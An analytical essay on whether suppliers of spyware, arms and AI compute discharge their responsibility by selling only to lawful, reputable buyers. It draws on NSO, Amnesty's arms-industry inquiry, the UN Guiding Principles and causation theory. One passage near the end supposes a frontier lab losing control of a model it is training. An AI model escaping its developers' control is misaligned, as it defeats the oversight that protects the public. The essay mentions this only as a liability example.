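# The legitimate-customer defense for suppliers of dangerous goods

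## What the legitimate-customer defense says

The legitimate-customer defense is the claim that a seller who supplies only lawful, licensed and reputable buyers has met its responsibility for what they do with the goods. Companies that sell rifles, military aircraft and spyware have relied on versions of it. The defense also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because the firms that train the most capable AI models are lawful, well-known companies that depend on computing power from the chip designer Nvidia and from cloud providers. If the defense is sound, the good standing of those firms largely clears their suppliers of responsibility for how the computing power is used.

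Sellers seldom spell out the defense, but NSO Group did so in its *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2021* (2021). NSO is the Israeli company behind Pegasus, a program that secretly collects data from a target's phone. The report lists 60 customers in 40 countries, all of them intelligence, law enforcement or military agencies. Export control authorities in Israel, Bulgaria and Cyprus regulated the company's sales. NSO had turned down more than $300 million of business because of its human rights reviews, and it kept a list of more than 55 countries to which it would not sell. Over three years, allegations of misuse amounted to less than 0.5% of the times customers used Pegasus. The company said it could not see whom its customers targeted, but could end a customer's access if it found misuse.

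### The argument and its premises

A seller of almost any dangerous product could borrow NSO's argument. In general terms it has three premises:

1. The harm that the goods do comes through misuse.
2. A buyer in good standing is unlikely to misuse the goods, and will answer for it if it does.
3. A seller who has checked the buyer's standing has done what anyone can ask of a seller.

The conclusion is that the seller has fulfilled its responsibility for the end use, meaning what the final holder does with the goods.

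Misuse breaks the rules or stated purpose of a sale, while ordinary use is what the buyer openly bought the goods for. Blaming misuse for harm makes reasonable sense for Pegasus, because NSO sells it for use against terrorism and serious crime, and an agency that uses it against a peaceful activist violates that purpose. It makes less sense for weapons whose ordinary use is harmful. After the First World War, the American company Electric Boat sold submarines to Peru, which was in a dispute with Chile. The Nye Committee's *Report of the Special Committee on Investigation of the Munitions Industry* (1936), from a US Senate inquiry into arms makers, quotes the company's president on the financing of Peru's purchases. The president wrote that the arms would not bring Peru victory over a much stronger rival and would make conflict more likely than if Peru bought nothing. The company sold them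 anyway, and a check for misuse would have found nothing wrong, because Peru was a recognized government equipping its own navy.

The claim that buyers in good standing rarely misuse the goods has weaker support than NSO's 0.5% figure suggests. The figure counts allegations, and people under secret surveillance usually don't know they have anything to allege. *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (Starks, 2026) describes a Pegasus infection on a Serbian student activist's phone that needed no click from the victim. It came to light after Apple warned the people targeted. Investigators have not established who operated the spyware.

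Poland, a member of the EU and NATO, offers a test of whether such buyers are held accountable for misuse. *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* (Starks, 2026) reports that Polish prosecutors said on December 1, 2026 that they had charged nine people over the use of Pegasus. The surveillance took place under a former governing party, Law and Justice. The present government says the targets included opposition politicians and members of the prime minister's family. If the charges are proven, a buyer with excellent standing misused the product, and prosecutors brought the charges only after Law and Justice had lost power.

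The premise about checking depends on what a seller can see and do after delivery. Amnesty International's *Outsourcing Responsibility* (2019) reports that arms companies often claim that state licensing officials carry out human rights checks for them and that the companies lose control of the goods at shipment. If both claims are true, there is little left to ask of the seller after the sale. NSO likewise says that only its customers operate Pegasus. Tusk alleged on December 2, 2026 that the company "had full access" to the information that Polish services collected. An Amnesty adviser told Starks that NSO's internal documents show it monitoring customer systems. NSO has long denied any access to the data and did not respond to questions about Tusk's allegation. The dispute matters because a seller who can watch the goods in use can do much more than vet the buyer once.

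### Three strengths of the conclusion

The conclusions sellers draw from these premises range from modest to sweeping, and it is easy to argue for a modest one and then rely on a sweeping one.

The absolute version of the defense holds that the customer's standing discharges all of the seller's responsibility, whatever the seller learns later. This follows from a familiar view of the state. In *Can Arms Be Sold Responsibly in the Global Market?*, the philosopher Byrne describes centuries-old assumptions about sovereignty that give each nation-state absolute control over war and weapons. Unless someone challenges them, Byrne writes, these assumptions "exonerate the arms industry of all responsibility" for what others do with its products. A Rolls-Royce spokesperson came close to this view when telling critics that governments, not companies, decide which export markets are acceptable. Byrne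 rejects the view, partly because many weapons never go to states at all, and partly because many arms makers are now more powerful than many of the states in question.

In the notice version, the buyer's standing discharges the seller's responsibility unless the seller has notice, meaning information from which it knows, or should know, that a particular buyer's use is dangerous. NSO's published policy fits this version, since the company promises to investigate accusations immediately and to act where it believes a misuse has occurred. The defense then depends heavily on what counts as notice. A criminal conviction of the buyer's officials surely would count, and a newspaper report or a record of abuse by a sister agency in the same country might. Notice includes what the seller should know because otherwise a seller could keep its defense by never checking how buyers use its goods.

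The mitigation version claims only that the buyer's standing lowers the seller's blame. If a buyer does harm, a company that vetted it and turned others away is less at fault than a dealer who sells to anyone. Few critics would deny this. But the defense in this form still leaves the seller with some blame, so it cannot support the claim that the seller has met its responsibility.

A single convincing case of a seller who knew what a licensed buyer was about to do, and shared the fault, would refute the absolute version of the defense but not the weaker notice version. To refute the notice version, a critic has to show that sellers have a duty even before they receive any warning. Critics usually propose a duty of due diligence, which requires a seller to keep investigating the harm its goods may do and to act on what it finds.

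### Lawful, licensed and reputable

Standing means the buyer's legal status, licenses and reputation, not what it does with the goods. These three come from different sources, and a buyer can have one without the others.

A buyer is lawful if no law bars the sale, whatever the buyer's reputation. During the first part of the Chaco War between Bolivia and Paraguay, both countries were lawful customers for American arms makers. Congress did not bar the sales until 1934. The United States did not set up its munitions control board until 1935, so neither army had needed a license from it.

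A licensed buyer has the exporting government's approval for the purchase. NSO has cited strict export licensing as a safeguard. Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now disputed this in The Record, pointing out that Israel had approved sales of Pegasus to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Azerbaijan, Serbia and Rwanda. An exporting government may base its approval on diplomacy as much as on the buyer's conduct.

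A buyer is reputable if outsiders, or the seller, think well of its record. The American neutrality law of 1935 imposed an arms embargo when foreign states went to war with each other, regardless of their reputations. A well-regarded democracy under attack would have been barred from buying arms along with its attacker.

Sellers can also set their own test of a customer's reputation. DW's *Heckler & Koch promises to sell guns ethically* (2016) reports that a manager at the German gunmaker said the company wanted to supply only countries that were clearly democratic, free of corruption, and in or close to NATO. Turkey failed the test despite being a NATO member.

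Most sellers' checks concern identity. A know-your-customer check establishes who a buyer is, who owns it and where the goods will be. It can confirm the buyer's legal status and help catch diversion, in which an approved buyer passes goods to an unapproved one. It is much less useful for predicting what an approved buyer will do with goods it keeps.

### What "responsibility" means

"Responsibility" can mean several things, and a buyer's good standing matters more to some of them than to others. The infected phone in Serbia shows how a supplier can be responsible in one sense but not in another.

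Causal responsibility concerns whether the seller's act helped to bring about the harm, regardless of the buyer's standing. Byrne relies on a "but-for" condition, under which the harm would not have happened without the goods, and also considers how much more probable the seller made the harm. Without NSO there would have been no Pegasus infection, but some spying would probably have gone on anyway, since researchers found a different program, NoviSpy, on two devices in the same wave of surveillance.

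Moral blame depends on what the seller knew or could have foreseen, and on what it could have done about it. The defense is stronger here because careful vetting is some evidence that the seller was not reckless. Whether NSO deserves blame for the Serbian case depends on who the customer was and what the company had reason to expect of it.

A legislature can remove a seller's legal liability without changing what the seller knew or caused. The US Congress did this in 2005 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which Byrne describes as exempting the arms industry from liability. A gun maker may therefore have a complete defense in court and still deserve blame.

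The duty to take care concerns what the seller should do from now on. The main standard is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding code for companies that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Amnesty International explains that under the principles a company must address harm that it causes or contributes to. It must also address harm that it neither caused nor contributed to if a business relationship directly links that harm to its products. By this standard, NSO could be blameless for the first infection and still have a duty to find out which customer was responsible and to prevent further infections. The company accepts at least part of this duty, since it says it stops any abuse it discovers.

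### Where the defense came from

Arms makers did not always claim to choose their customers. In Shaw's 1905 play *Major Barbara*, the cannon maker Andrew Undershaft represents the older attitude. He will arm anyone who offers "an honest price", whether burglar or policeman. His wife, Lady Britomart, would sell to people whose cause is just and refuse "foreigners and criminals". Her rule, which Undershaft rejects, is an early, comic form of the legitimate-customer defense.

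The Nye Committee, which held 93 hearings between September 1934 and February 1936, found real companies behaving much like Undershaft. It found bribery and sales to rival sides. Boeing's agent in China sold ten planes to the Canton government, then reported that the deal was stimulating sales to the recognized government in Nanking. But according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, the committee found little support for the theory that arms makers had conspired to draw the United States into the First World War.

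In 1935, the U.S. Congress passed an act that created a National Munitions Control Board and required arms manufacturers to register and exporters to get a license. The Nye Committee expected the board to keep arms from "other than recognized governments", and a company could offer its license as proof that its buyer was acceptable. But Peru and Chile, whose arms purchases had troubled the committee, were both recognized governments.

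### The defense and the supply of compute

Sellers often combine the defense with two other excuses. One is that refusing a buyer changes nothing, because a competitor would fill the order. The other is that a seller of goods with many harmless uses is not responsible for the harmful ones. Neither depends on who the buyer is, so a seller can still use them when its customers turn out not to be legitimate.

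Suppliers of compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, can make all of these arguments. Nvidia designs the chips, and contract manufacturers make them. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro build the chips into machines. Cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon buy the machines and rent out time on them. The frontier AI labs at the end of the chain, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, train the most capable models. Some companies fill more than one role. Google, for example, runs both a cloud business and a lab.

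Because the supply chain is long, each supplier can point to the good standing of the next company in it. Nvidia may sell directly to a server maker or a cloud provider, with the lab one or two sales further on. Chips can also be diverted, and checking who holds them is a sensible response to that. Such checks don't address the risk of training a very capable model, which is what labs openly buy compute to do. If such a model caused serious harm, the harm could come from an approved customer using the chips as the seller intended.

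## What arms companies say, and what their critics answer

Arms makers have had to defend sales to approved customers for much longer than compute suppliers have, and they have left a fuller record of their reasons. Much of that record comes from Amnesty International, which questioned 22 companies in 2018. Those that replied seldom relied on the buyer's good standing alone.

### Amnesty's inquiry

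Between September and December 2018, Amnesty compared the companies' policies with the UN Guiding Principles. It picked the nine largest firms in a ranking by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, as well as leading firms from a range of countries and some smaller makers of armored vehicles and small arms.

Amnesty also sent each company 12 questions by letter, asking among other things whether its human rights checks covered how customers used its products and whether it made those checks independently of government licensing. The last question was whether the company had ever withdrawn a product or service on human rights grounds because of its own analysis, without a law or embargo requiring it. An example would have supported the notice version of the defense by showing that a company had acted on a warning about a lawful buyer.

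Eight companies replied: Airbus, BAE Systems, Leonardo, Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, Rolls-Royce, Saab and Thales. The other 14 did not: Arquus, Avibras, Boeing, Dassault Aviation, Elbit Systems, Embraer, General Dynamics, Heckler & Koch, Herstal Group, Norinco, Northrop Grumman, Remington Outdoor, Rosoboronexport and Zastava.

None of the eight companies tried to answer the 12 questions. Five sent short statements about their commitment to human rights and the strict regulation of their industry, and Raytheon referred Amnesty to an earlier letter. Thales and Leonardo described their procedures at more length but gave no example of how these had affected a sale. In November 2018 Amnesty asked the eight a simpler question, whether they would stop supplying a customer that kept misusing equipment when every other remedy had failed, whatever the licensing authorities said. Saab, Thales and BAE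 answered, but none described a case in which it had done so.

Amnesty is a campaigning organization with a stake in the matter, and it intervened in a court case against British arms licenses for Saudi Arabia. It chose which sentences to quote from the companies' letters, but it printed companies' objections to its findings in an annex, so readers can check some of the companies' reasons in their own words.

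A bigger limitation is that a company's letter about its policy is weak evidence of what the company does. Amnesty acknowledged that it could not measure how well the companies' procedures worked. A company may screen its customers less carefully than it claims, or more carefully than its confidential contracts allow it to say. A failure to reply is also hard to interpret, since Heckler & Koch did not reply even though it had already adopted an unusually strict policy on customers.

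### The reasons companies gave

BAE told Amnesty, "We trade with legitimate governments". Saab wrote that countries have a right and an obligation to protect their citizens and borders. This defense is partly fair, because most states need armed forces, and a company that sells only to states will at least refuse criminals and private militias. But a government's legitimacy is weak evidence of how it fights. All eight companies that replied supplied the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen. The coalition's members were recognized governments, and its airstrikes had caused most of the civilian casualties that the UN human rights office documented there.

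The most common reason companies gave was that the decision belongs to the state. Rolls-Royce said that it acted with integrity by working within export control laws, and Airbus said that it monitored changes in the law so that its sales complied with sanctions. Lockheed Martin pointed out that both the US executive branch and Congress approve its exports. Amnesty had earlier traced a bomb fragment, found at the site of a deadly strike on homes in Yemen, to Raytheon's plant in Arizona. When Amnesty asked about the fragment, Raytheon replied that it did not give out information on products or customers, and that exports went through "a multifaceted review" by the US government. BAE's chairman, Sir Roger Carr, told activist shareholders in 2016 that the company would stop supplying Saudi Arabia when the British government told it to. In 2019 Carr said that investigating how the coalition used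 BAE's products in Yemen was also a matter for the government.

Deferring to the state is reasonable up to a point, since governments have intelligence services and embassies that companies lack. But they also license exports for reasons that have little to do with the buyer's conduct. *The Arms Trade and International Law*, the Geneva Academy's summary of a December 2025 seminar of lawyers, researchers and campaigners, gives an example. A participant with direct experience said the US Army told staff to find foreign buyers for Javelin anti-tank missiles, because a larger order would lower the price of the Army's own missiles. The seminar's rules kept speakers anonymous, so outsiders cannot check the story. If it is accurate, a license for such a sale would be poor evidence that anyone had examined the buyer closely.

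Arms companies sometimes argue publicly over who should receive arms, which makes it hard for them to maintain that the question is outside their role. Germany suspended arms sales to Saudi Arabia after the killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, which held up aircraft and missiles that other countries built with German parts. Tom Enders, the head of Airbus, complained of "a kind of moral superelevation" in Germany's approach to arms exports, and Leonardo's chief executive also criticized the suspension. *(Dis)Arming the Responsibility of Western Arms Producers*, an E-International Relations report on an academic workshop, describes a similar pattern across the industry in which companies rely on the state's moral authority to present themselves as ethical, then claim to be "just a business" when critics object to a sale.

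Thales mainly argued that after delivery "our company has no control at all over the use – or misuse" of its technology. It could not recall products or disable them remotely, and it thought customers would see any attempt to do so as a breach of sovereignty. Suppliers surely do lose control of ammunition once they deliver it, but much less so of combat aircraft, which need parts and skilled maintenance for decades. BAE's Saudi subsidiary, for example, employed 6,100 people, and the company's work in the country included maintaining Typhoon jets and providing training for them. Saab took nearly the opposite position to Thales, telling Amnesty that arms exports create a "mutual dependency" that a supplier can use to influence the customer.

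Amnesty cites the drug industry to show that sellers can restrict how lawful buyers use a product. More than 50 healthcare companies have acted to keep their drugs out of executions in American prisons, which are government bodies carrying out court sentences. Some manufacturers refused to sell to prisons, or sold only through wholesalers that promised not to supply them, and then audited those wholesalers. According to Amnesty, the supply of these drugs for executions dried up across the United States, although some states switched to other substances or methods, or hid where their drugs came from. The comparison fits spare parts and servicing better than munitions, because an army can store a bomb for years while a prison needs fresh supplies of drugs.

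Leonardo and BAE also said that they screened their customers. Leonardo described what are largely know-your-customer checks, covering a customer's type, ownership, reputation and presence on blacklists. It makes further checks on sales to "sensitive countries", a list that included Yemen but neither Saudi Arabia nor the United Arab Emirates, the two states leading the air campaign there. Amnesty asked why, and had received no answer on that point when it published. Leonardo objected that it was "not completely fair" to describe it as merely following licensing law, since the law did not require all of its checks.

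BAE's policy is closer to what critics want. It requires employees to consider whether a product's end use could reasonably be expected to violate human rights, and to refer riskier sales to more senior staff, if necessary to the chief executive. But when Amnesty asked about Saudi Arabia, BAE answered that the British government approved and oversaw its activities there.

BAE also rejected the title of Amnesty's report, *Outsourcing Responsibility*. It called the charge of outsourcing "false and misleading", arguing that governments make the law, companies comply with it, and governments have reserved the final decision on whether an export meets the internationally agreed criteria. On this view, BAE had outsourced nothing because the judgment was never its to make. This objection is serious, and Amnesty can answer it only by showing that companies have a duty separate from the state's. But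 BAE had weakened its case by adopting a policy under which its employees make part of that judgment themselves. Its trust in the government's decision also looked less justified seven weeks later, when the Court of Appeal in London ruled that ministers had approved Saudi licenses without assessing whether the coalition had already broken the laws of war.

### Heckler & Koch's list of countries

Heckler & Koch has gone further than any of the companies that replied to Amnesty. The German gunmaker keeps its own list of acceptable countries, which is shorter than the one German law would allow. According to DW's *Heckler & Koch becomes world's most ethical gunmaker* (2017), the company chose this strategy in spring 2016, disclosed it only toward the end of a yearly auditor's report, and confirmed it when shareholders asked in August 2017. DW described it as the first arms firm to make such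 a commitment. The campaigner Grässlin (2020) records that management announced in March 2020, after talks with critical shareholders, that it would apply the policy consistently.

Heckler & Koch's current policy, set out in its *Management Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2024, is to sell to "green countries", which are the members of NATO and the EU plus Switzerland, New Zealand, Australia and Japan. The company may also approve sales case by case to countries the German government classes as partners, such as South Korea and Ukraine. Its website adds a looser category, "some states that share the European value system".

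Heckler & Koch appears to keep to its policy. According to its accounts, all of its revenue in 2023 came from green countries, as did 99.97% in 2024, when €109,000 out of €343.4 million came from elsewhere. This record counters the claim that only a government can decide which markets are acceptable, since the company has been making that decision for years without any apparent conflict with its own government.

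Even so, the policy depends entirely on the standing of the buyer's country and includes no test of what a particular army or police force does with its rifles. The criteria have also changed. In 2016 a manager cited democracy and corruption, and Turkey did not meet the standard. The 2024 terms go by membership, so Turkey would qualify because it belongs to NATO. The company also earned 32% of its 2024 revenue from the commercial market, not from armed forces, police or other agencies. The United States is by far the largest commercial market for guns, and a country's NATO membership does not indicate what a private customer there will do with a pistol.

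### Duties under the UN Guiding Principles

Critics usually base a company's separate duty on the UN Guiding Principles. What a company should do under them depends on how it is involved in the harm.

- **Causing harm.** The company's own activity does the damage, for example when an arms factory poisons its workers. The company should stop, and should provide a remedy.
- **Contributing to harm.** The company helps someone else to do the damage. It should end its contribution, use its influence to reduce whatever harm remains, and provide or cooperate in a remedy.
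- **Being directly linked to harm.** Only a business relationship connects the company's products to the damage. The company should still try to prevent or reduce the harm, and it may have to increase its influence over the other party in order to do so.

The legal scholars Machiko Kanetake and Cedric Ryngaert write in *Arms Exporters’ Corporate Liability for Due Diligence Failures* (Lieber Institute, 2023) that the category of direct links may cover makers of parts, software and machine tools for weapons, as well as companies that sell through brokers. Having a respectable manufacturer as its immediate customer does not exempt a component maker.

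Amnesty argues that a supplier that is only linked to a specific harm may come to contribute to it if it knows of the harm and does nothing about it for a long time. It applied this argument to Raytheon because both the company's relationship with the Saudi forces and the violations had lasted so long. Notice of harm therefore increases a seller's duties, but even before notice, a company should carry out due diligence and account publicly for what it has done.

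Amnesty suggests that arms companies use their leverage, meaning their influence over customers, by writing compliance with the laws of war into contracts, regularly reviewing each customer's record, and suspending supplies if the customer breaks the terms. Many companies already take similar steps to prevent bribery. They vet and audit their agents, and often limit contracts to two years so that they can repeat the checks. Lockheed Martin has said that it would "rather walk away from business" than risk breaking anti-corruption law. Companies are probably stricter about bribery largely because anti-bribery law carries penalties and the Guiding Principles do not.

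Arms companies may also have less leverage over governments than Amnesty implies. France has long justified its arms exports partly by saying that they give it influence over customers. Participants at the Geneva Academy seminar concluded that the exports had neither improved Egypt's human rights record nor enabled France to moderate how Saudi Arabia and the Emirates fought in Yemen. If a major power gets so little influence from its arms sales, a single company may get even less. Under the Guiding Principles, however, a lack of leverage does not excuse the seller. Amnesty reads them as requiring a company to stop supplying goods if it cannot otherwise prevent or adequately reduce the harm.

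Under the principles, a company's responsibility also exists "over and above compliance with national laws", so the company might have to refuse a sale that its government has licensed. This contradicts the absolute version of the defense, although a company breaks no law by rejecting the principles.

### Sovereignty, secrecy and competition

In 2022 the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights explained in a note that the Guiding Principles cover arms transfers. Many in the industry disagree, maintaining that their unique position and close ties to governments put them outside the principles (Baydas 2025, *Human Rights Due Diligence Within the Arms Industry*). In December 2025, participants in Geneva described companies as still arguing that they cannot, and should not, be expected to run checks on sovereign states. The same companies showed some willingness to check their own suppliers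 for problems such as forced labor.

The principles apply to all businesses regardless of sector, so their wording doesn't favor the industry. Sovereignty is a good reason why a company can't direct a foreign army, but a much weaker reason for selling to one, because a state's right to defend itself does not include a right to buy from any particular company.

The American Bar Association's Center for Human Rights also published guidance in 2022 on how an arms company can build a due diligence program that includes monitoring end use. The center warns that relying on the government's own checks may not be enough. Companies answer that they lack the information. Baydas, who is a program director at the center and so has an interest in defending its approach, replies that suppliers often stay in contact with customers for years through training, maintenance and upgrades, and that they can write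 transparency clauses into their contracts.

This reply is only partly convincing. Technicians who service an aircraft may learn how often it flies without learning what it hit, but their company can still read a public UN report about its customer. Some of the secrecy also comes from the sellers. When Amnesty asked the French company Arquus about armored vehicles that had appeared in Egyptian crackdowns, Arquus said that its contract barred it from discussing the details. Such a contract may explain why a company says little in public, but the company could still know how its products are used.

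Arms companies also complain that if due diligence is voluntary, careful companies lose business to careless ones. They add that a company may offend its own government, usually its biggest customer, by refusing a sale the government supports. Baydas answers that the responsibility applies regardless, and that good due diligence lowers legal risk and attracts investors and employees. Baydas gives no figures for these benefits, and investors who care mainly about returns may not be persuaded.

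Heckler & Koch refuses to sell to most of the world's governments, and this plainly has not ruined it. The company was close to bankruptcy a decade ago, and in August 2026 the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Heckler & Koch macht so viel Gewinn wie noch nie* reported that its profits were the highest ever. But Russia's invasion of Ukraine led NATO and EU countries, which the company does sell to, to spend far more on weapons during those years. A firm whose main customers were in the Gulf would have lost more sales under the same policy.

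Itochu, a Japanese trading conglomerate, signed a memorandum of understanding with Elbit Systems, one of Israel's largest defense contractors, at the request of Japan's defense ministry. The arrangement was lawful, but Itochu ended it in 2024, after the International Court of Justice ordered provisional measures that January in South Africa's genocide case against Israel. According to Baydas, the company's policies require it to decline even a legal sale if the risk to human rights or to its reputation is unacceptable.

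Itochu thus acted on outside information about a lawful partner that its own government had wanted it to work with. The case is an imperfect counterexample to the defense, because Itochu had agreed to cooperate with another company, not to sell weapons to an army. Itochu may also have cared as much about its reputation as about human rights. Still, the case shows that a company can treat a court's order about a country as notice, without waiting for its own government to forbid the business.

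### What the law requires

An export license makes a sale lawful, but Baydas writes that it does not protect the seller from civil or criminal liability for what follows. Companies often cite the license as a defense anyway. Prosecutors then have to show that the company knew, or should have known, that it could not rely blindly on the state's approval. Participants in the Geneva seminar said that some companies now present their own due diligence as a defense to criminal charges.

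Official bodies have sometimes accepted the industry's view. In 2016 three campaign groups complained that Boeing and Lockheed Martin had supplied Saudi Arabia without due diligence. They filed the complaint with the US government office that handles cases under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. The OECD is a group of mostly wealthy countries, and its guidelines include human rights standards similar to the UN's. The office declined to mediate because it found the companies' conduct "inextricably intertwined" with the decisions of the American and Saudi governments.

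French and EU law treat arms companies differently. Since 2017 France has required its largest companies, including Thales and Dassault Aviation, to publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious human rights violations. Amnesty found that the first reports from arms companies contained little about specific risks. In 2024 the EU adopted a Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which requires large businesses to look for human rights and environmental harm across their operations and value chains. Campaigners wanted it to cover arms sales, but Baydas explains that the adopted text left out the arms sector because export controls already regulate it. Raytheon and BAE had made a similar argument to Amnesty.

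## Philosophical arguments for and against the defense

The reasons arms companies gave Amnesty rest on four broader arguments: that the buyer's own choice separates the seller from the harm, that a seller may trust others to do their part, that the buyer has the authority to decide how the goods are used, and that checking buyers lowers the risk. Philosophers and legal theorists have examined all four, though often when discussing burglars and careless drivers.

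### The buyer as an intervening agent

If a waiter sets a table and a diner picks up the knife and stabs someone, few people would say that the waiter caused the stabbing, even though the waiter's act was necessary for it. The example appears in MIT OpenCourseWare's class notes *Hart and Honoré, selections from Causation in the Law*. The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave this intuition its standard form in their 1959 book *Causation in the Law*. They held that a second person's free, deliberate and informed act breaks the causal connection between the first person's act and the harm. As Summers (2018) explains in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, the second person must also intend to exploit the situation that the first one created.

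British judges have applied this rule to a supplier. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in the criminal courts, discusses a man who gave a drug user a syringe of heroin. The user injected himself and died. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the supplier had not caused the death, because the user had made a voluntary and informed decision. A bomb maker can similarly argue that it only made the deaths possible and that the air force caused them, because the air force chose the target and knew what the bomb would do.

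Honoré also gave a moral reason for limiting causes in this way, summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. If everyone whose help was necessary for an outcome counted as its author, a student's success in an exam would belong equally to the parents, the teacher and the doctor, and people would have no achievements or failures of their own.

Hart and Honoré did not apply the rule if the second person acted under duress, or without important information or a fair choice. They also did not apply it if the first person gave the second a reason to act, such as a bribe. A free choice also leaves the connection intact if the first person provided "an opportunity, known to be commonly exploited, for doing harm". The MIT OpenCourseWare notes give the example of leaving a car unlocked in an area with many thefts.

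All of these exceptions could apply to sellers. A company that hides a defect leaves its buyer uninformed, and one that pays a commander to attack has supplied a reason. A company that sells rifles to a police force known for shooting demonstrators has provided an opportunity of the kind Hart and Honoré described. The buyer's standing matters to the argument mainly through this last exception, because a good record is some evidence that the buyer won't exploit the opportunity. Otherwise the argument protects a seller whoever the customer is, since a gang leader's decision to shoot can be as free, deliberate and informed as a general's. Taken alone, the argument supports Shaw's cannon maker, who would arm both burglars and policemen.

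The philosopher Joel Feinberg objected to the rule because, in his view, the more we could expect someone's behavior, the less likely it is to break the causal connection, even if the behavior is voluntary. *Novus Actus and Beyond* applies this to a woman who threw acid over her former partner. After many months of worsening pain, he asked for euthanasia, and doctors in Belgium, where it is legal, agreed. His decision was careful and well informed, but the article argues that she still caused his death, because her attack had left him with such a strong reason to die. A jury convicted her only of causing grievous bodily harm, so the point remains open to dispute.

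Few sellers put anything like that pressure on a buyer, which counts in their favor. But a seller can often expect a particular use, such as an army at war dropping the bombs it orders. Feinberg's test therefore does little to excuse a seller for the harms of ordinary use. It does more when the harm comes from a misuse that nobody had reason to predict.

Defenders can reply that Hart and Honoré considered this objection and still held that a free act breaks the causal connection, even when the act is natural and probable. Otherwise, they argued, a person would become more responsible as other people's vices became more predictable. This reply has some force, but a seller who did not cause the harm may still be complicit in it. The British legal scholar Glanville Williams, who adopted the rule, wrote that the last free agent bears responsibility "along with his accomplices". The legal philosopher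 Michael Moore goes further in *Causing, aiding, and the superfluity of accomplice liability*, where he lists the intervening-agent argument among the "bad reasons" for thinking that accomplices don't cause harm.

The rule was also meant to describe how people think about causes, and their thinking may be mistaken. Summers reads Hart and Honoré as explaining how judges and ordinary people pick out causes, without showing that their choices are justified. Psychologists have since tested such judgments in experiments, but a finding that most people excuse the seller would not show that the seller deserves to be excused.

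### Whether the rule covers accidents

Under Hart and Honoré's rule, a second person's act breaks the causal connection between the first person and a harm only if the second person intended that harm, which nobody does in an accident. Suppose that a licensed mining company buys explosives, and the store where it keeps them blows up and kills people in the next village. The company freely bought and stored the explosives, but it did not intend the explosion. Its choice therefore does not break the connection between the seller and the deaths, at least not in the way a deliberate bombing would.

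The seller might instead call the explosion a coincidence, which Hart and Honoré also treated as breaking the causal chain. They defined a coincidence as a very unlikely conjunction of independent events that matters to the outcome and that nobody arranged. In one of their examples, a man punches another, and a falling tree then kills the victim. The attacker caused the bruises but not the death. If the victim had died because of a rare heart weakness, the attacker would have caused the death, since the weakness was already there when he struck. Explosives that blow up in storage are more like the weak heart than the tree, because they were already dangerous when the company sold them. Lightning hitting the store might qualify as a coincidence, but a storekeeper's ordinary mistake probably would not.

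Carelessness by the buyer is a harder case. Judges have faced a similar problem when a driver injures a pedestrian and a hospital then treats the injury badly. They usually ask whether the treatment was so abnormal that it no longer counts as a consequence of the driving. Poor treatment is often not that abnormal, so the driver remains responsible along with the hospital. By analogy, a seller could cite a buyer's extraordinary recklessness as a defense, but not the sort of lapse that occurs in any large organization.

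The argument thus works best for deliberate misuse, which a reputable buyer is less likely to commit, and worst for accidents, which can happen to anyone. If a frontier AI lab lost control of a model it was training, it would not have intended the damage, so its compute suppliers could not describe it as an intervening agent in Hart and Honoré's sense. They could still say that the lab was in charge and should answer first. That seems right, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in most legal contexts a party can be responsible for the whole of a harm even if it was only one of the causes.

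### Trusting buyers and regulators

Sellers can argue that they should be able to trust others to do their part, just as drivers with a green light trust the cross traffic to stop. Traffic would hardly move without that trust. On this view, regulators have a duty to examine buyers, buyers have a duty to train their staff and obey the law, and sellers have a duty to make sound goods and follow the export rules. In *Reckless Complicity*, Kadish (1997), an American scholar of criminal law, describes the policy behind this view, which is that ordinary business would become insecure if people had to worry about every crime that others might commit with the help of their lawful acts. This is one reason American criminal law usually punishes helpers only if they meant to help, although some courts accept knowledge as enough.

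Kadish's example shows the limits of trust. An employee who is ill in bed needs some papers from his employer's safe, so he gives the combination to a man he knows to be a career burglar, aware that the man may use it again. The burglar later returns and empties the safe. The employee didn't want the theft, but he accepted a serious risk of it for his own convenience. Few people would blame him if he had given the combination to a colleague with a clean record. The buyer's standing matters far more to the argument from trust than to the intervening-agent argument, so the legitimate-customer defense is stronger when it appeals to trust.

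Kadish concludes that concern for lawful business does not rule out holding people responsible for recklessly helping with some crimes. He sees the real obstacle as an individualist ethic under which other people's conduct is generally not one's own affair. He finds this ethic deeply rooted but questionable, yet he still advises against widening the criminal law because of how American criminal justice works in practice. A seller may therefore escape punishment for reasons that have little to do with whether trusting the buyer was right.

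Trust is most obviously unreasonable when there is evidence against the person trusted. A driver who sees another car speeding toward a red light should brake. The political philosopher Christensen describes a comparable warning from Hong Kong in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*. In September 2014, the police there used tear gas against peaceful protesters. A British firm had supplied the gas with the British government's approval. In July 2015, that government issued another license to a company for unlimited quantities of tear gas and other crowd-control equipment. The police fired thousands of rounds of tear gas at demonstrators in 2019. Organizations that rate political freedom still described Hong Kong that year as partly free or as a flawed democracy, but after 2014 a supplier had good reason to expect the police to use more tear gas at protests.

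It is also unreasonable to trust someone who hasn't checked the danger. BAE relied on British ministers, who had not assessed whether the Saudi-led coalition had already broken the laws of war. Trust can even be circular. The seller relies on the license, the licensing official relies on the buyer's assurances, and the buyer assumes that a reputable company would not sell it anything too dangerous to handle. All three feel reassured, although none has investigated the danger. A seller can guard against this by finding out what the regulator examined.

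A supplier needs to judge a buyer's intentions and competence separately. A hospital may have entirely trustworthy aims and still lack the equipment to store a radioactive source safely. If nobody yet knows how to control a hazard, even the best buyer can't prevent harm, and the supplier's confidence in the buyer's character is irrelevant.

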